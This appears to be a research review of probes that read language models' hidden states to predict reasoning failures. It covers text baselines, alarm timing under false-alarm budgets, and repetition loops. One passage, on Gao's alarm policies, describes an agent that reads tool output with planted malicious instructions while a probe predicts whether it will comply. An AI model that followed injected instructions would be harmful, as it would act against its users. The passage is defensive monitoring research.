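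Predictions of success made from the question may become less accurate as models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, its success rate rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so the model may still encode some of the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

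A difficulty signal is still useful for *routing*, which means choosing a model for each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options, including GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort. For every question, they picked the option with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − k × cost

where k sets how much cost matters. Suppose k is 0.2, and a small model costs 0.1 and a large one 1. On an easy question with predicted chances of 0.90 and 0.95, the small model wins by 0.88 to 0.75. On a hard one with chances of 0.30 and 0.80, the large model wins by 0.60 to 0.28. On MATH, this method matched the 92 per cent accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its highest effort for about 70 per cent less money. On the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, it matched the best option for 37 per cent less.

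A difficulty signal works for routing because the routing decision comes before the attempt. It doesn't help a monitor select which of five attempts at the same problem to stop, because all five get the same score.

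## Comparing the probe with what the text already shows

Even a probe that distinguishes correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem may only be detecting something already visible in the text, such as rambling or a false equation. To show that hidden states contain a sign of failure that the text does not reveal, researchers have to compare the probe with a *text baseline*, a predictor that uses only the same text.

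### What makes the comparison fair

A hidden state depends on the question and on everything the model has written up to that token, so a fair text baseline has to use both. Researchers can't try every possible predictor, but they can try several and compare the probe with the strongest. They should also score the probe and the baseline on the same attempts and report an interval for the difference. They can get this interval by resampling the problems many times, along with all their attempts, and recomputing both scores each time. Separate intervals for the two scores are less informative because an unusually easy sample can raise both.

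Subhnil and colleagues set their criterion before evaluating their probes. A probe counted as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC beat that of the strongest baseline without hidden states by at least 0.05 and the interval for the difference excluded zero. A lead of 0.05 means the probe ranks about five more of every 100 random right–wrong pairs correctly. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops researchers from deciding what counts as a meaningful lead after seeing their results. The interval alone would not be enough because, with about 120,000 held-out traces per model, even a lead of 0.005 would be clearly different from zero but would hardly matter.

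### A signal in the first step

Yuan and colleagues base their claim of hidden error awareness largely on comparing the probe with the text. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe on the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier using word frequencies from the same step had 0.590. Correct and incorrect traces did not differ significantly in length or in how many numbers they contained, and almost none expressed doubt.

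The samples are small. The probe's score comes from 89 traces and has a 95 per cent interval of 0.634 to 0.840. Even if the text's score of 0.590 were exact, the low end of that interval would exceed it by only 0.044. Yuan and colleagues give the sample for the text comparison as 200 traces, so the two scores may not come from the same attempts. They also report no interval for the difference. The small sample also affects their statement that the first step captures 98 per cent of the full trace's performance. The full trace scored 0.800 in the sample of 89, but 0.953 in another test on 200 problems.

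The text classifier was also at a disadvantage because it read only the first step, whereas the hidden state depends on the question too. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the question's difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues, using a different Qwen model, got an AUROC of 0.68 from word frequencies in the question alone. Classifiers of this kind usually ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish "subtract 3 from 16" from "subtract 16 from 3".

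Yuan and colleagues say that the signal is present "before any error appears in text", but they did not mark where the first error in each trace occurs. Some errors may be in the first step, which can be a large part of a short solution. One of their examples, which has only two steps, asks how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model correctly works out 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The probe gives the finished trace a 0.932 chance of being wrong. The paper presents this as an error with no surface cues, but anyone who knows that a week has 7 days could spot it from the text.

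The comparison with text also covers only one of the study's nine models. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the average probe scores of right and wrong traces was 0.11 after the first step and grew to 0.38 over the trace. Yuan and colleagues argue that a probe that only measured text quality would not produce this pattern, but scores based on the text alone would also separate more as written errors accumulate.

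To hold the problem fixed, they sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces on the problems that had both. The effect size d is the difference between the average scores of right and wrong traces, divided by the scores' standard deviation. The last column converts d to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This conversion assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

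| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Average score, right traces | Average score, wrong traces | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The probe seems to detect something about the attempt in three of these models, though much less than the pooled score of 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B suggests. In a fifth model, which had reinforcement learning for reasoning, the difference was in the opposite direction and could easily be due to chance. Because these probes read the last token of the full trace, after the model had written its answer, the check supports the claim that a probe can assess a finished solution but does not test the first-step signal.

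### What the confidence ratings show

The confidence ratings that Qwen2.5-3B gave its own answers averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Despite this small gap, the ratings distinguished right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.674. Yuan and colleagues also report that 65 per cent of wrong traces fell in what they call the "unfaithful region", with a confidence rating of at least 4 and a probe score above 0.5. With whole-number ratings, an average of 4.55 is possible only if more than three-quarters of the wrong traces got a 4 or a 5. The confidence condition therefore excludes less than a quarter of them, and the 65 per cent mostly reflects how often the probe flagged a wrong trace.

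A model's rating also depends on how the researcher asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a two-point penalty for a wrong answer. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. On the numerical scale, 13,121 of 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher, but the model passed on 27 per cent of those same questions when wrong answers were penalised. The small gap between 4.55 and 4.87 may therefore be partly due to the scale. A different format might have revealed doubt in the model's behaviour without reading hidden states.

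### How a stronger baseline shrinks the gap

Subhnil and colleagues compared their probe with two classifiers that used eleven features of the trace's text. These included how often the model checks its work or backtracks (judged from lists of cue words), where the final answer appears, and the number of sentences. One classifier used logistic regression, and the other used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and can therefore learn how features interact. For example, frequent backtracking might be a bad sign only in short traces.

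| Predictor of a right or wrong answer | AUROC, Qwen3-4B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on text features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Boosted classifier on text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.814 | 0.809 |

The probe beats the boosted classifier by 0.035 for the smaller model and 0.036 for the larger, so it misses the 0.05 threshold for both. The intervals, 0.032 to 0.039 and 0.032 to 0.040, lie entirely below the threshold. The probe would have passed for both models if it had been compared with logistic regression, which it beats by 0.059 and 0.071.

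The probe and the hidden states are the same in both comparisons, so the probe's lead changes because the text baseline does. The lead includes any patterns in the text that the baseline missed but a better classifier would have found. A classifier that uses eleven features cannot check a calculation or compare the working with the question, so a more capable one would probably reduce the lead further. A better probe could increase the lead, but this one was already powerful, a small transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters that read hidden states from many steps of the trace. A linear probe might well have done worse. Both the probe and the text classifiers used complete traces, so the result applies to detecting a wrong answer after the reasoning has ended.

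Text baselines can also change conclusions about which layers contain a signal. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and looked for the earliest layer at which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.65. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, the probe at that layer scored lower than a classifier using word frequencies in the prompt. These 12 included nine of the 11 combinations that tested factual recall. On school mathematics, the probe beat the word-frequency classifier in all four combinations, but that classifier scored only 0.50 to 0.63. Its low scores could mean that the mathematics prompts contain little information about disagreement, or only that word frequencies fail to capture it.

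*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that hidden states improve accuracy in predicting whether an answer is right by at most about three percentage points over the strongest prompt baseline, which is within the noise. The paper argues that this is expected because correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, and the model need not represent that relation. Its hidden states must, however, encode whether it refuses a question or makes up an answer, because the model itself determines that.

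Text baselines explain the success of some probes but not others. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reexamined four well-known probing studies by training simple classifiers on their input text. One study had read users' age, gender, education and social status from hidden states with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg's classifier reached 92 to 98 per cent from the conversations alone, which the original researchers had generated to reveal those traits. Another study had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. When trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier scored 49 per cent, no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97 per cent. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help to judge translations, so the probes must have relied on something else.

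### When the label and the format coincide

In some datasets, no baseline can establish what a probe detects. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model represents different types of reasoning differently. Qwen3-14B received 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe on the last token of the prompt at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy.

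Sahoo and colleagues then *residualised* the hidden states: they used regression to predict each entry from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and kept only the part that the regression could not predict. The probe's accuracy on this remainder fell to about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3. They conclude that the original separation came entirely from format.

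But the design guarantees this fall, whatever the probe was detecting. Every deductive task came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so each label corresponds to exactly one dataset. Regressing out the dataset subtracts each dataset's average from its hidden states. Suppose one entry of the hidden state tracked deduction perfectly, with values of 9, 10 and 11 for three deductive tasks and 1, 2 and 3 for three inductive ones. After the subtraction, both sets become −1, 0 and 1, and the entry no longer distinguishes them.

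The same is true of the hidden state as a whole. Once all three classes have the same average, the slope of the logistic-regression loss is zero when every weight is zero. Because the loss is convex, this is its minimum, so the best linear probe ignores the hidden states and guesses. A real representation of reasoning type would have disappeared as completely as a representation of format.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the dataset may remove genuine signal. They leave a milder test, which would regress out only the number of options and the response length, for future work. Their other checks do not settle the question either. The probe was still almost perfect when they kept only the two benchmarks with four options per question, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was right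 33.3 per cent of the time. It should have reached 67 per cent, because it could identify every αNLI task, the only type with two options, and guess between the other two types. This baseline therefore seems not to have worked properly.

They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three reasoning types, and the closest description was the intended one in 42.5 per cent of cases. This suggests that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks, although this inference depends on how well the descriptions capture each type. The probing result shows that this design cannot distinguish a representation of reasoning type from a representation of the dataset, but it does not show that the probe detects only format.

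A failure probe would have the same problem if its examples of failure came from a competition benchmark and its examples of success from school mathematics. Regressing out the benchmark would reduce the score to chance, but otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting which benchmark each problem came from.

### Matched data and regression

The most reliable remedy is to collect data in which the unwanted variable can't help the probe. A researcher might pair each failing prefix with a successful one for the same problem, with the same length and format. In an extreme case, Miglani and colleagues compared programs that differed by one small edit. However, matching reduces the amount of data. Kirin's 1,164 questions yielded only 237 pairs of right and wrong attempts. Matching also controls only for the variables the researcher matches, so two prefixes of equal length can still differ in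 wording.

When matching is impractical, researchers can regress out the known variables, as long as these do not determine the label. Subhnil and colleagues adjusted the probe's score instead of the hidden states, removing what they could predict from trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the larger one, so these variables explain some of the probe's success but not all.

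The remaining 0.73 and 0.72 are hard to interpret. Linear regression removes only the linear effects of measured variables, so if the difficulty ratings are rough, much of the real difficulty stays in the score. Regression can also remove too much. A trace may be long because the attempt is going badly and the model keeps starting again, in which case length is a symptom of the failure. Length should still be removed when testing whether hidden states reveal more than the text, because it is visible in the text, but there is no reason to remove it when the only goal is an accurate monitor.

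### Measuring what hidden states add

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also understate what the hidden states add, because the two may detect different failures. Suppose there are 100 failures and 100 successes. In 70 of the failures the model rambles, and a text baseline detects exactly those. The text of the other 30 looks normal, and a probe detects only those. Each predictor gives all remaining attempts the same low score. The baseline's AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the probe's is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Subtraction gives −0.20, which suggests that the hidden states add nothing. A classifier that used both would detect every failure and score 1, so the hidden states add 0.15 to the baseline's score.

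Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring this addition directly. Researchers train one probe on the baseline features B joined to the hidden state h, and another on B joined to a list of zeros of the same length as h. The result is

score of [B, h] − score of [B, 0]

The hidden state then gets credit only for what it adds to B, and loses nothing for lacking information that B already has.

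Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit ELMo, the language model from Hewitt and Liang's control-task experiments. When they simply subtracted a word-identity baseline, the first layer held 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech and the second held 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers had therefore come from a loss of information about word identity, which the baseline already supplied.

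Results on reasoning failures show the same effect. On Kirin's second set of logic questions, the probe and the baseline scored almost the same, but combining them still gave an uncertain gain of 0.053. When Subhnil and colleagues added their probe's score to the eleven text features, performance rose by 0.037 for the smaller model and 0.041 for the larger. These gains are slightly bigger than the probe's leads when used alone and much more certain than Kirin's, but they are still below 0.05.

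The combined probe has to be able to use the surface features. In earlier versions of the study, Kirin compressed the hidden states and the surface features together before training. The hidden states supplied 24,576 numbers, while the handful of surface features kept about 0.01 per cent of the weight in one dataset. The combined probe therefore scored about the same as one with no surface features. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the surface features afterwards.

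A model computes its hidden states from the text, so the best possible reader of the question and prefix would always do at least as well as the best possible probe. Hewitt and colleagues address this by measuring *usable* information, which depends on what a chosen family of classifiers can extract. They compare this to encryption. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the decrypted version, but someone without the key can use only the decrypted one.

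In their definition, the uncertainty that remains about the outcome Y, given some input R, is

H(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log(probability given to the actual outcome) that any classifier in the family can achieve from R

The usable information that hidden states add is H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h), where Y is whether the reasoning fails, B is the visible text, h is the hidden states, and both entropies are measured using a chosen family of classifiers. If that family contains only linear classifiers, a positive difference means that a linear classifier can find signs of failure more easily with the hidden states than from the text alone. A better reader might still find those signs in the text.

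For this reason, Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's score. Where no single baseline is the obvious choice, Garg recommends reporting a series of baselines, each including all the information in the one before. For a reasoning trace, the first baseline might use only the question, and later ones could add the length of the prefix, then its words, and finally a language model's assessment of it. Readers could then see which addition, if any, erases the probe's lead.

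### A language model as the reader

The strongest text baseline is a capable language model that reads the same question and prefix. Kirin tested two such models, both fine-tuned to predict whether the eventual answer would be right, on the first set of logic questions. The test used only attempts that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens.

| Predictor | AUROC | Probe's lead, with 95% interval |
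|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | – |
| Word frequencies | 0.641 | 0.118 (0.032 to 0.206) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B as reader | 0.552 | 0.206 (0.074 to 0.324) |
| DeBERTa-v3-large as reader | 0.770 | −0.012 (−0.081 to 0.054) |

DeBERTa, an older type of model that reads text but does not generate it, did about as well as the probe, while the Qwen reader did poorly. If Kirin had tried only Qwen, the probe would have seemed to detect a great deal that a language model could not find in the text. A language model is therefore not automatically a strong baseline, and Qwen's poor result probably reflects how it learned the task more than what the text contains. The test had only 45 wrong answers, so either the probe or DeBERTa could be modestly better.

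DeBERTa's result also depends on how the attempts are labelled. Some attempts gave more than one final answer, and when Kirin relabelled them by the first instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. The text classifiers did well again on the second set of questions, which used the first final answer from the start. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, DeBERTa ranked 72 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly, the word-frequency classifier 75 per cent and the probe 74 per cent. So the within-question signal described in the previous section, which seems to reflect hasty answers, was also available in the first 48 tokens of text.

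Yuan and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-3B whether its finished answers were true. The probability it gave to "true" had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.953 for the probe on full traces. Agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.823. However, the probe was trained on 100 labelled problems, while the model had no such training for judging its answers. Fine-tuning the same model on those labels, and giving it only the question and first step, would be a fairer test of whether the first-step signal is absent from the text.

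Neither Kirin nor Subhnil and colleagues used a frontier model as the reader. Such a model could often solve the problem itself and compare its own working with the prefix, so it would be hard for a probe on a small model to beat. Reading every prefix this way takes far more computation than running a probe, so a probe that only matched the reader could still be the better monitor. But matching the reader would not support the claim that hidden states reveal a failure before a competent reader could detect it.

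## Measuring how far ahead of the failure an alarm comes

A probe that beats every text baseline may still raise its alarm too late. Measuring an alarm's timing requires a label for where the failure begins and a threshold for raising the alarm, neither of which is used in calculating AUROC.

When a monitor scores every token, researchers usually compute AUROC from the highest score in each response, regardless of where it occurs. De Negri and colleagues tested the effect of this by rearranging the scores of real probes for repetition loops. In one version, they shuffled each response's scores among its tokens. In another, they kept the highest score and set the rest to the minimum. Both versions preserved each response's highest score, so the AUROC stayed the same, at 0.998 or above. But when they allowed false alarms on only 1 per cent of healthy responses, the shuffled monitors raised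 their first alarm before the loop in about 95 per cent of cases, while the monitors with only the highest score kept did so in 1 or 2 per cent. The shuffled version couldn't be run live, because it moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response. Still, the test shows that monitors with the same near-perfect AUROC can differ greatly in how often they warn before a failure.

De Negri and colleagues cite a similar case from medicine. The Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis in hospital patients, had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. This fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 for those made before doctors had ordered the first relevant test or treatment. The model may have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

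### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues propose a protocol called PREWARN, short for "pre-onset warning evaluation". For repetition loops, it works like this:

1. Mark the onset in every failing response.
2. Choose a *false-alarm budget*, the largest share of healthy responses on which the monitor may raise an alarm. Then set the threshold as low as the budget allows on validation data. With 100 healthy validation responses and a 5 per cent budget, the threshold goes just above the sixth-highest of their peak scores, so that five of them raise an alarm.
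3. Run the monitor on the test data with the same threshold. The first alarm is at the first token whose score reaches the threshold.
4. Compare the alarms with the onset.

The threshold has to be fixed in advance because lowering it makes alarms come earlier. A monitor with a threshold of zero would raise an alarm at the first token of every response.

PREWARN uses several measures because each one can mislead by itself:

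| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of failing responses on which the monitor raises any alarm | Alarms after the onset count in full |
| Early-warning rate | Of the failing responses with an alarm, the share whose first alarm comes before the onset | Leaves out failures the monitor missed |
| Lead | Median distance between the first alarm and the onset, over failing responses with an alarm | Also leaves out missed failures, and hides how much the distance varies |
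| Warning coverage | Share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags | Rises if the monitor flags more tokens everywhere |
| Pre-window coverage | Share of the tokens before those 256 that the monitor flags | A high value could mean foresight or indiscriminate flagging |

For example, a monitor that raised an alarm on only 4 of 100 loops, each time before the onset, would have an early-warning rate of 100 per cent.

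The early-warning rate also needs a chance level. De Negri and colleagues calculate one from *random alarms*, a monitor that flags every token with a fixed small probability, chosen to meet the same false-alarm budget. Its first alarm can fall anywhere in a response, so it often comes before a late onset by chance.

All of these measures depend on the onset labels. In 10 of 139 looping responses from one of the models studied, the AI judge that marked the loops placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the human reviewer did. With a label that late, an alarm raised well inside the loop would count as an early warning.

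### Warnings of repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues tested the protocol on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama and Mistral. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A response failed if it entered a loop and stayed there until the limit. The linear probes read one layer of the unchanged model. Their training labels turned positive 256 tokens before the onset, to train them to respond early. The table gives the results on test prompts from the same sources as the training data, with a 5 per cent false-alarm budget.

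| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping test responses | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| Probe's AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Early-warning rate | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Early-warning rate of random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens early | 137 tokens early | 108 tokens late |
| Warning coverage | 19% | 9% | 3% |
| Pre-window coverage | 6% | 3% | 5% |

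The probes warned before most loops on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral, they detected almost every loop but usually only after it had begun, and they flagged the last 256 tokens before the onset no more often than earlier text. The table makes random alarms look better than they were, because they caught only about a third of loops. They came before the onset in 6 to 10 per cent of all loops.

For comparison, De Negri and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the token limit. The rule had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models because every loop reaches the limit and very few healthy responses do, but it can never give advance warning of a loop.

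The other baselines were fixed formulas that measured repetition in the text or the model's confidence in its next token. None warned much more often than random alarms. One repetition measure flagged 21 per cent of the warning window on Apertus, slightly more than the probe did, but it also flagged 13 per cent of the earlier text, and its median first alarm came 148 tokens after the onset. It was mostly identifying responses that were repetitive throughout. None of these baselines was trained, so the comparison does not show whether a trained text classifier, like the one that matched Kirin's probe, could warn as early as the probe.

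The results also depend heavily on the false-alarm budget. With a 1 per cent budget, the early-warning rates fell to 43 per cent on Apertus, 18 per cent on Llama and 8 per cent on Mistral, and the median first alarm came after the onset on all three. Long leads are easier to get when more false alarms are allowed. De Negri and colleagues cite *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of loops in reasoning models, which reported leads of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens but false-positive rates of 24 to 34 per cent.

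The probes did worse on competitive programming and medical reasoning, two sources kept out of training. The early-warning rates were 46 per cent on Apertus (from only 24 loops), 20 per cent on Llama and 12 per cent on Mistral. However, the false-alarm rate was only about 0.3 per cent, so the threshold was much stricter on these sources than intended. The early-warning rates were close to those for the 1 per cent budget on familiar sources, so much of the drop may come from the threshold rather than a weaker signal.

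De Negri and colleagues also caution that the probes may partly be tracking response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a healthy response would have ended, so a response that ran past that point was already suspicious. The probes also flagged more tokens in healthy responses as these grew longer. A simple check would be to compare the probes with an alarm raised at a fixed length, chosen so that 5 per cent of healthy responses reach it. The length rule they tested raises an alarm only at the token limit, so it doesn't measure how much warning length alone would give.

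Loops are convenient to study because they have a fairly clear beginning and, by the definition used here, never end. But a model can start looping after sound reasoning, and it can make a false step without repeating anything. Although the results on Apertus and Llama show that a linear probe can predict one kind of failure before it begins, they are weaker evidence than they may seem that probes can predict mistakes in reasoning.

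### How many alarms are right

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent sounds low, but healthy responses usually far outnumber failures. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 responses fail, which is close to the rate for Apertus. The monitor raises an alarm on 5 per cent of the 970 healthy responses, or 48.5 on average. If it also catches every failure, the share of its alarms that are right is

30 / (30 + 48.5) = 0.38

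About 62 per cent of the alarms are false, even though the monitor misses no loops. If only 66 per cent of the correct alarms come before the onset, about 20 of the 78.5 alarms, or one in four, correctly warn of a loop before it begins. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 76 per cent of alarms would be correct, but at that rate the probe on Apertus gave advance warning of fewer than half of the loops. Which setting is better depends on what an alarm triggers. Sampling a new response after a false alarm wastes a little computation, while calling in a person is much more expensive.

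The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the example of a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per check. If a healthy task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe to recognise the steps just before a robot-control model failed. Within failed attempts, the probe separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. They set the warning threshold so that only 5 per cent of steps would exceed it when the robot's camera view was undisturbed, but this still produced an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt under those conditions. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the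 robot often failed even with an undisturbed view.

Gao's experiments show that a high AUROC does not guarantee useful alarms. An agent built on a small Qwen model read tool output containing planted malicious instructions. Before the agent's next action, a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. The agent made up to ten attempts at each case, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against the false-alarm budget. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. At the threshold set for a 5 per cent budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. Two other monitors, calibrated for a 10 per cent budget, raised false alarms on 18.7 and 20 per cent of test cases, probably because the calibration cases differed from the test cases.

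Setting a strict threshold also takes a minimum amount of data. Suppose researchers set the threshold at the highest score among m independent healthy cases. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5 per cent is then at most 0.95^m. Bringing that chance down to 5 per cent requires

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4

or 59 healthy cases. For a 10 per cent budget, the minimum is 29. In another experiment, Gao had only 23 healthy cases and declined to set a threshold at all, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, and Gao avoids reporting that as a success.

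### Lead times created by the design

A long lead can also come from the way researchers set up the test, as Sánchez Andreu (2026) found in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, an audit of an earlier version of the same work. The monitor tracked the vibrations of 17 machine bearings until they wore out. It learned what was normal from an early part of each bearing's life, then looked for departures from that. The median warning came 190 minutes before the end.

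But the learning period ended at 20 per cent of each bearing's total lifetime, which is known only once the bearing has failed. All 17 warnings came within five minutes of the end of the learning period. A bearing that lasted 100 minutes would therefore get a lead of about 80 minutes, and one that lasted 500 minutes about 400, regardless of the vibrations. The rank correlation between lead and lifetime was exactly 1. In a second analysis, Sánchez Andreu set the learning period to a fixed amount of elapsed time. The monitor then gave a usable warning on six of nine bearings, with a median lead of 1.5 minutes. A baseline built from ten simple properties of the signal gave a usable warning on all nine, with a median lead of 74 minutes.

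Reading a probe a tenth of the way through every reasoning trace would create the same relation between lead and length. Reading it at a fixed early token can also create this relation when the end is far away. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection...*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) had a small reasoning model attempt 200 competition problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model never finished reasoning in 38 per cent of attempts. They trained linear probes to predict these failures from hidden states at nine points between the 50th and 300th token, and suggest that a probe at token 50 could flag such attempts roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tokens before the failure becomes unambiguous.

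This figure follows from where they read the probe and where they stopped the model. They didn't set an alarm threshold or mark when the failure began, so a random guess at token 50 would have the same lead. The probes also predicted poorly, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.62. This was on average 0.035 above a baseline that used repetition and the model's uncertainty, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

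Even those scores may be inflated, because Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value. A useless probe's scores vary around 0.5, so this raises their average. With five test groups of about 40 problems each, a useless probe would average about 0.58 if they applied the correction within each group, and about 0.53 if they applied it once to the average of the five. These estimates use the formula given earlier for the spread of a useless probe's AUROC.

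### Timing alarms against errors in reasoning

No published study seems to have measured how often a probe on hidden states raises an alarm before the first wrong step in a reasoning trace, with a limit on false alarms set in advance. The closest studies each include some parts of such a test.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures delay from a labelled onset at a controlled false-alarm rate. It uses 2,700 responses in which people had marked the statements that the model made up, and 943 contained at least one. The task was to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the first such statement began. At an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens of sound text, the fastest detector caught only 24 per cent of onsets, and it reacted 11.5 tokens after the ones it caught. If a miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the average delay for such detectors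 was 56 to 66 tokens. A rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens is also high. If errors at different tokens were independent, a sound response of 120 tokens would have a 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

Itkin compares these delays with a theoretical minimum from the mathematics of change detection:

average delay ≥ log(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms, and D measures how much evidence each token after the onset provides that something has changed. With γ = 100 and an estimated D of 3.5, the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. The formula is approximate and assumes that text before the onset looks the same as text with no failure coming. Early warning is possible only if that assumption is false, so this framework measures only how late an alarm is. Itkin's detectors use the text and token probabilities instead of hidden states, and they look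 for unsupported statements rather than faulty deductions.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states from reasoning traces. Claude 4.5, a model from Anthropic, labelled each sentence of more than 10,000 traces as sound or not, and people checked a sample. A probe scored each sentence using a weighted average of its hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, with an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe caught about a third of the faulty sentences in the first third of a trace and over 80 per cent of those in the last third. Its AUROC, however, fell from about 0.89 to 0.82. Judged by AUROC, the probe would seem to work best early in the trace, where its alarms miss the largest share of faulty sentences.

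Lu and colleagues' probe reads the sentence it evaluates, so it can detect an error no sooner than the model has written it. Testing for advance warning would require predicting the error from hidden states recorded before the sentence begins. The detector in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) also looks for the first error in a trace, but the version that works without labels needs the finished trace, so it can't give advance warning.

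The onset of a reasoning error is also much harder to label than the start of a loop. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists marked the first step containing a genuine error in model-written solutions. When two of them both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent for random choices. A probe's alarm that comes one step before the onset marked by one expert could easily come at or after the onset marked by another. A lead of only a step or two would therefore need to appear under each expert's labels separately.

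## Locating the step at which a trace goes wrong

A monitor that locates the step where a trace went wrong could return the model to the last good step instead of discarding the whole trace. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could find that step from hidden states, using the two Qwen3 models whose wrong traces they had sorted into capability gaps, failures partway and near misses. Their probes were small transformers, so if these could not find the step, a linear probe on the same hidden states probably could not either.

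### Which wrong answers the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues' *confidence probe*, which detected wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.81, learned only from final answers. They counted a wrong trace as missed if, at the last step, the probe still gave it at least a 50 per cent chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, smaller model | Missed, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
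| Failure partway | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The high miss rates partly reflect the cutoff. About 80 per cent of the smaller model's traces and 83 per cent of the larger model's were right, so even a well-calibrated probe will give many wrong traces a better than even chance of being right. The differences between failure types are more informative. They persist among traces with similar best reachable values at step 0 (the highest rollout success rate at any prefix of the trace). When this value was above three-quarters for the larger model, the probe missed 82 per cent of failures partway and 48 per cent of near misses. After adjustment for this value, trace length, answer position and difficulty, the gap was only 3.7 percentage points for the smaller model but 12.5 for the larger, above the 8 points that Subhnil and colleagues required.

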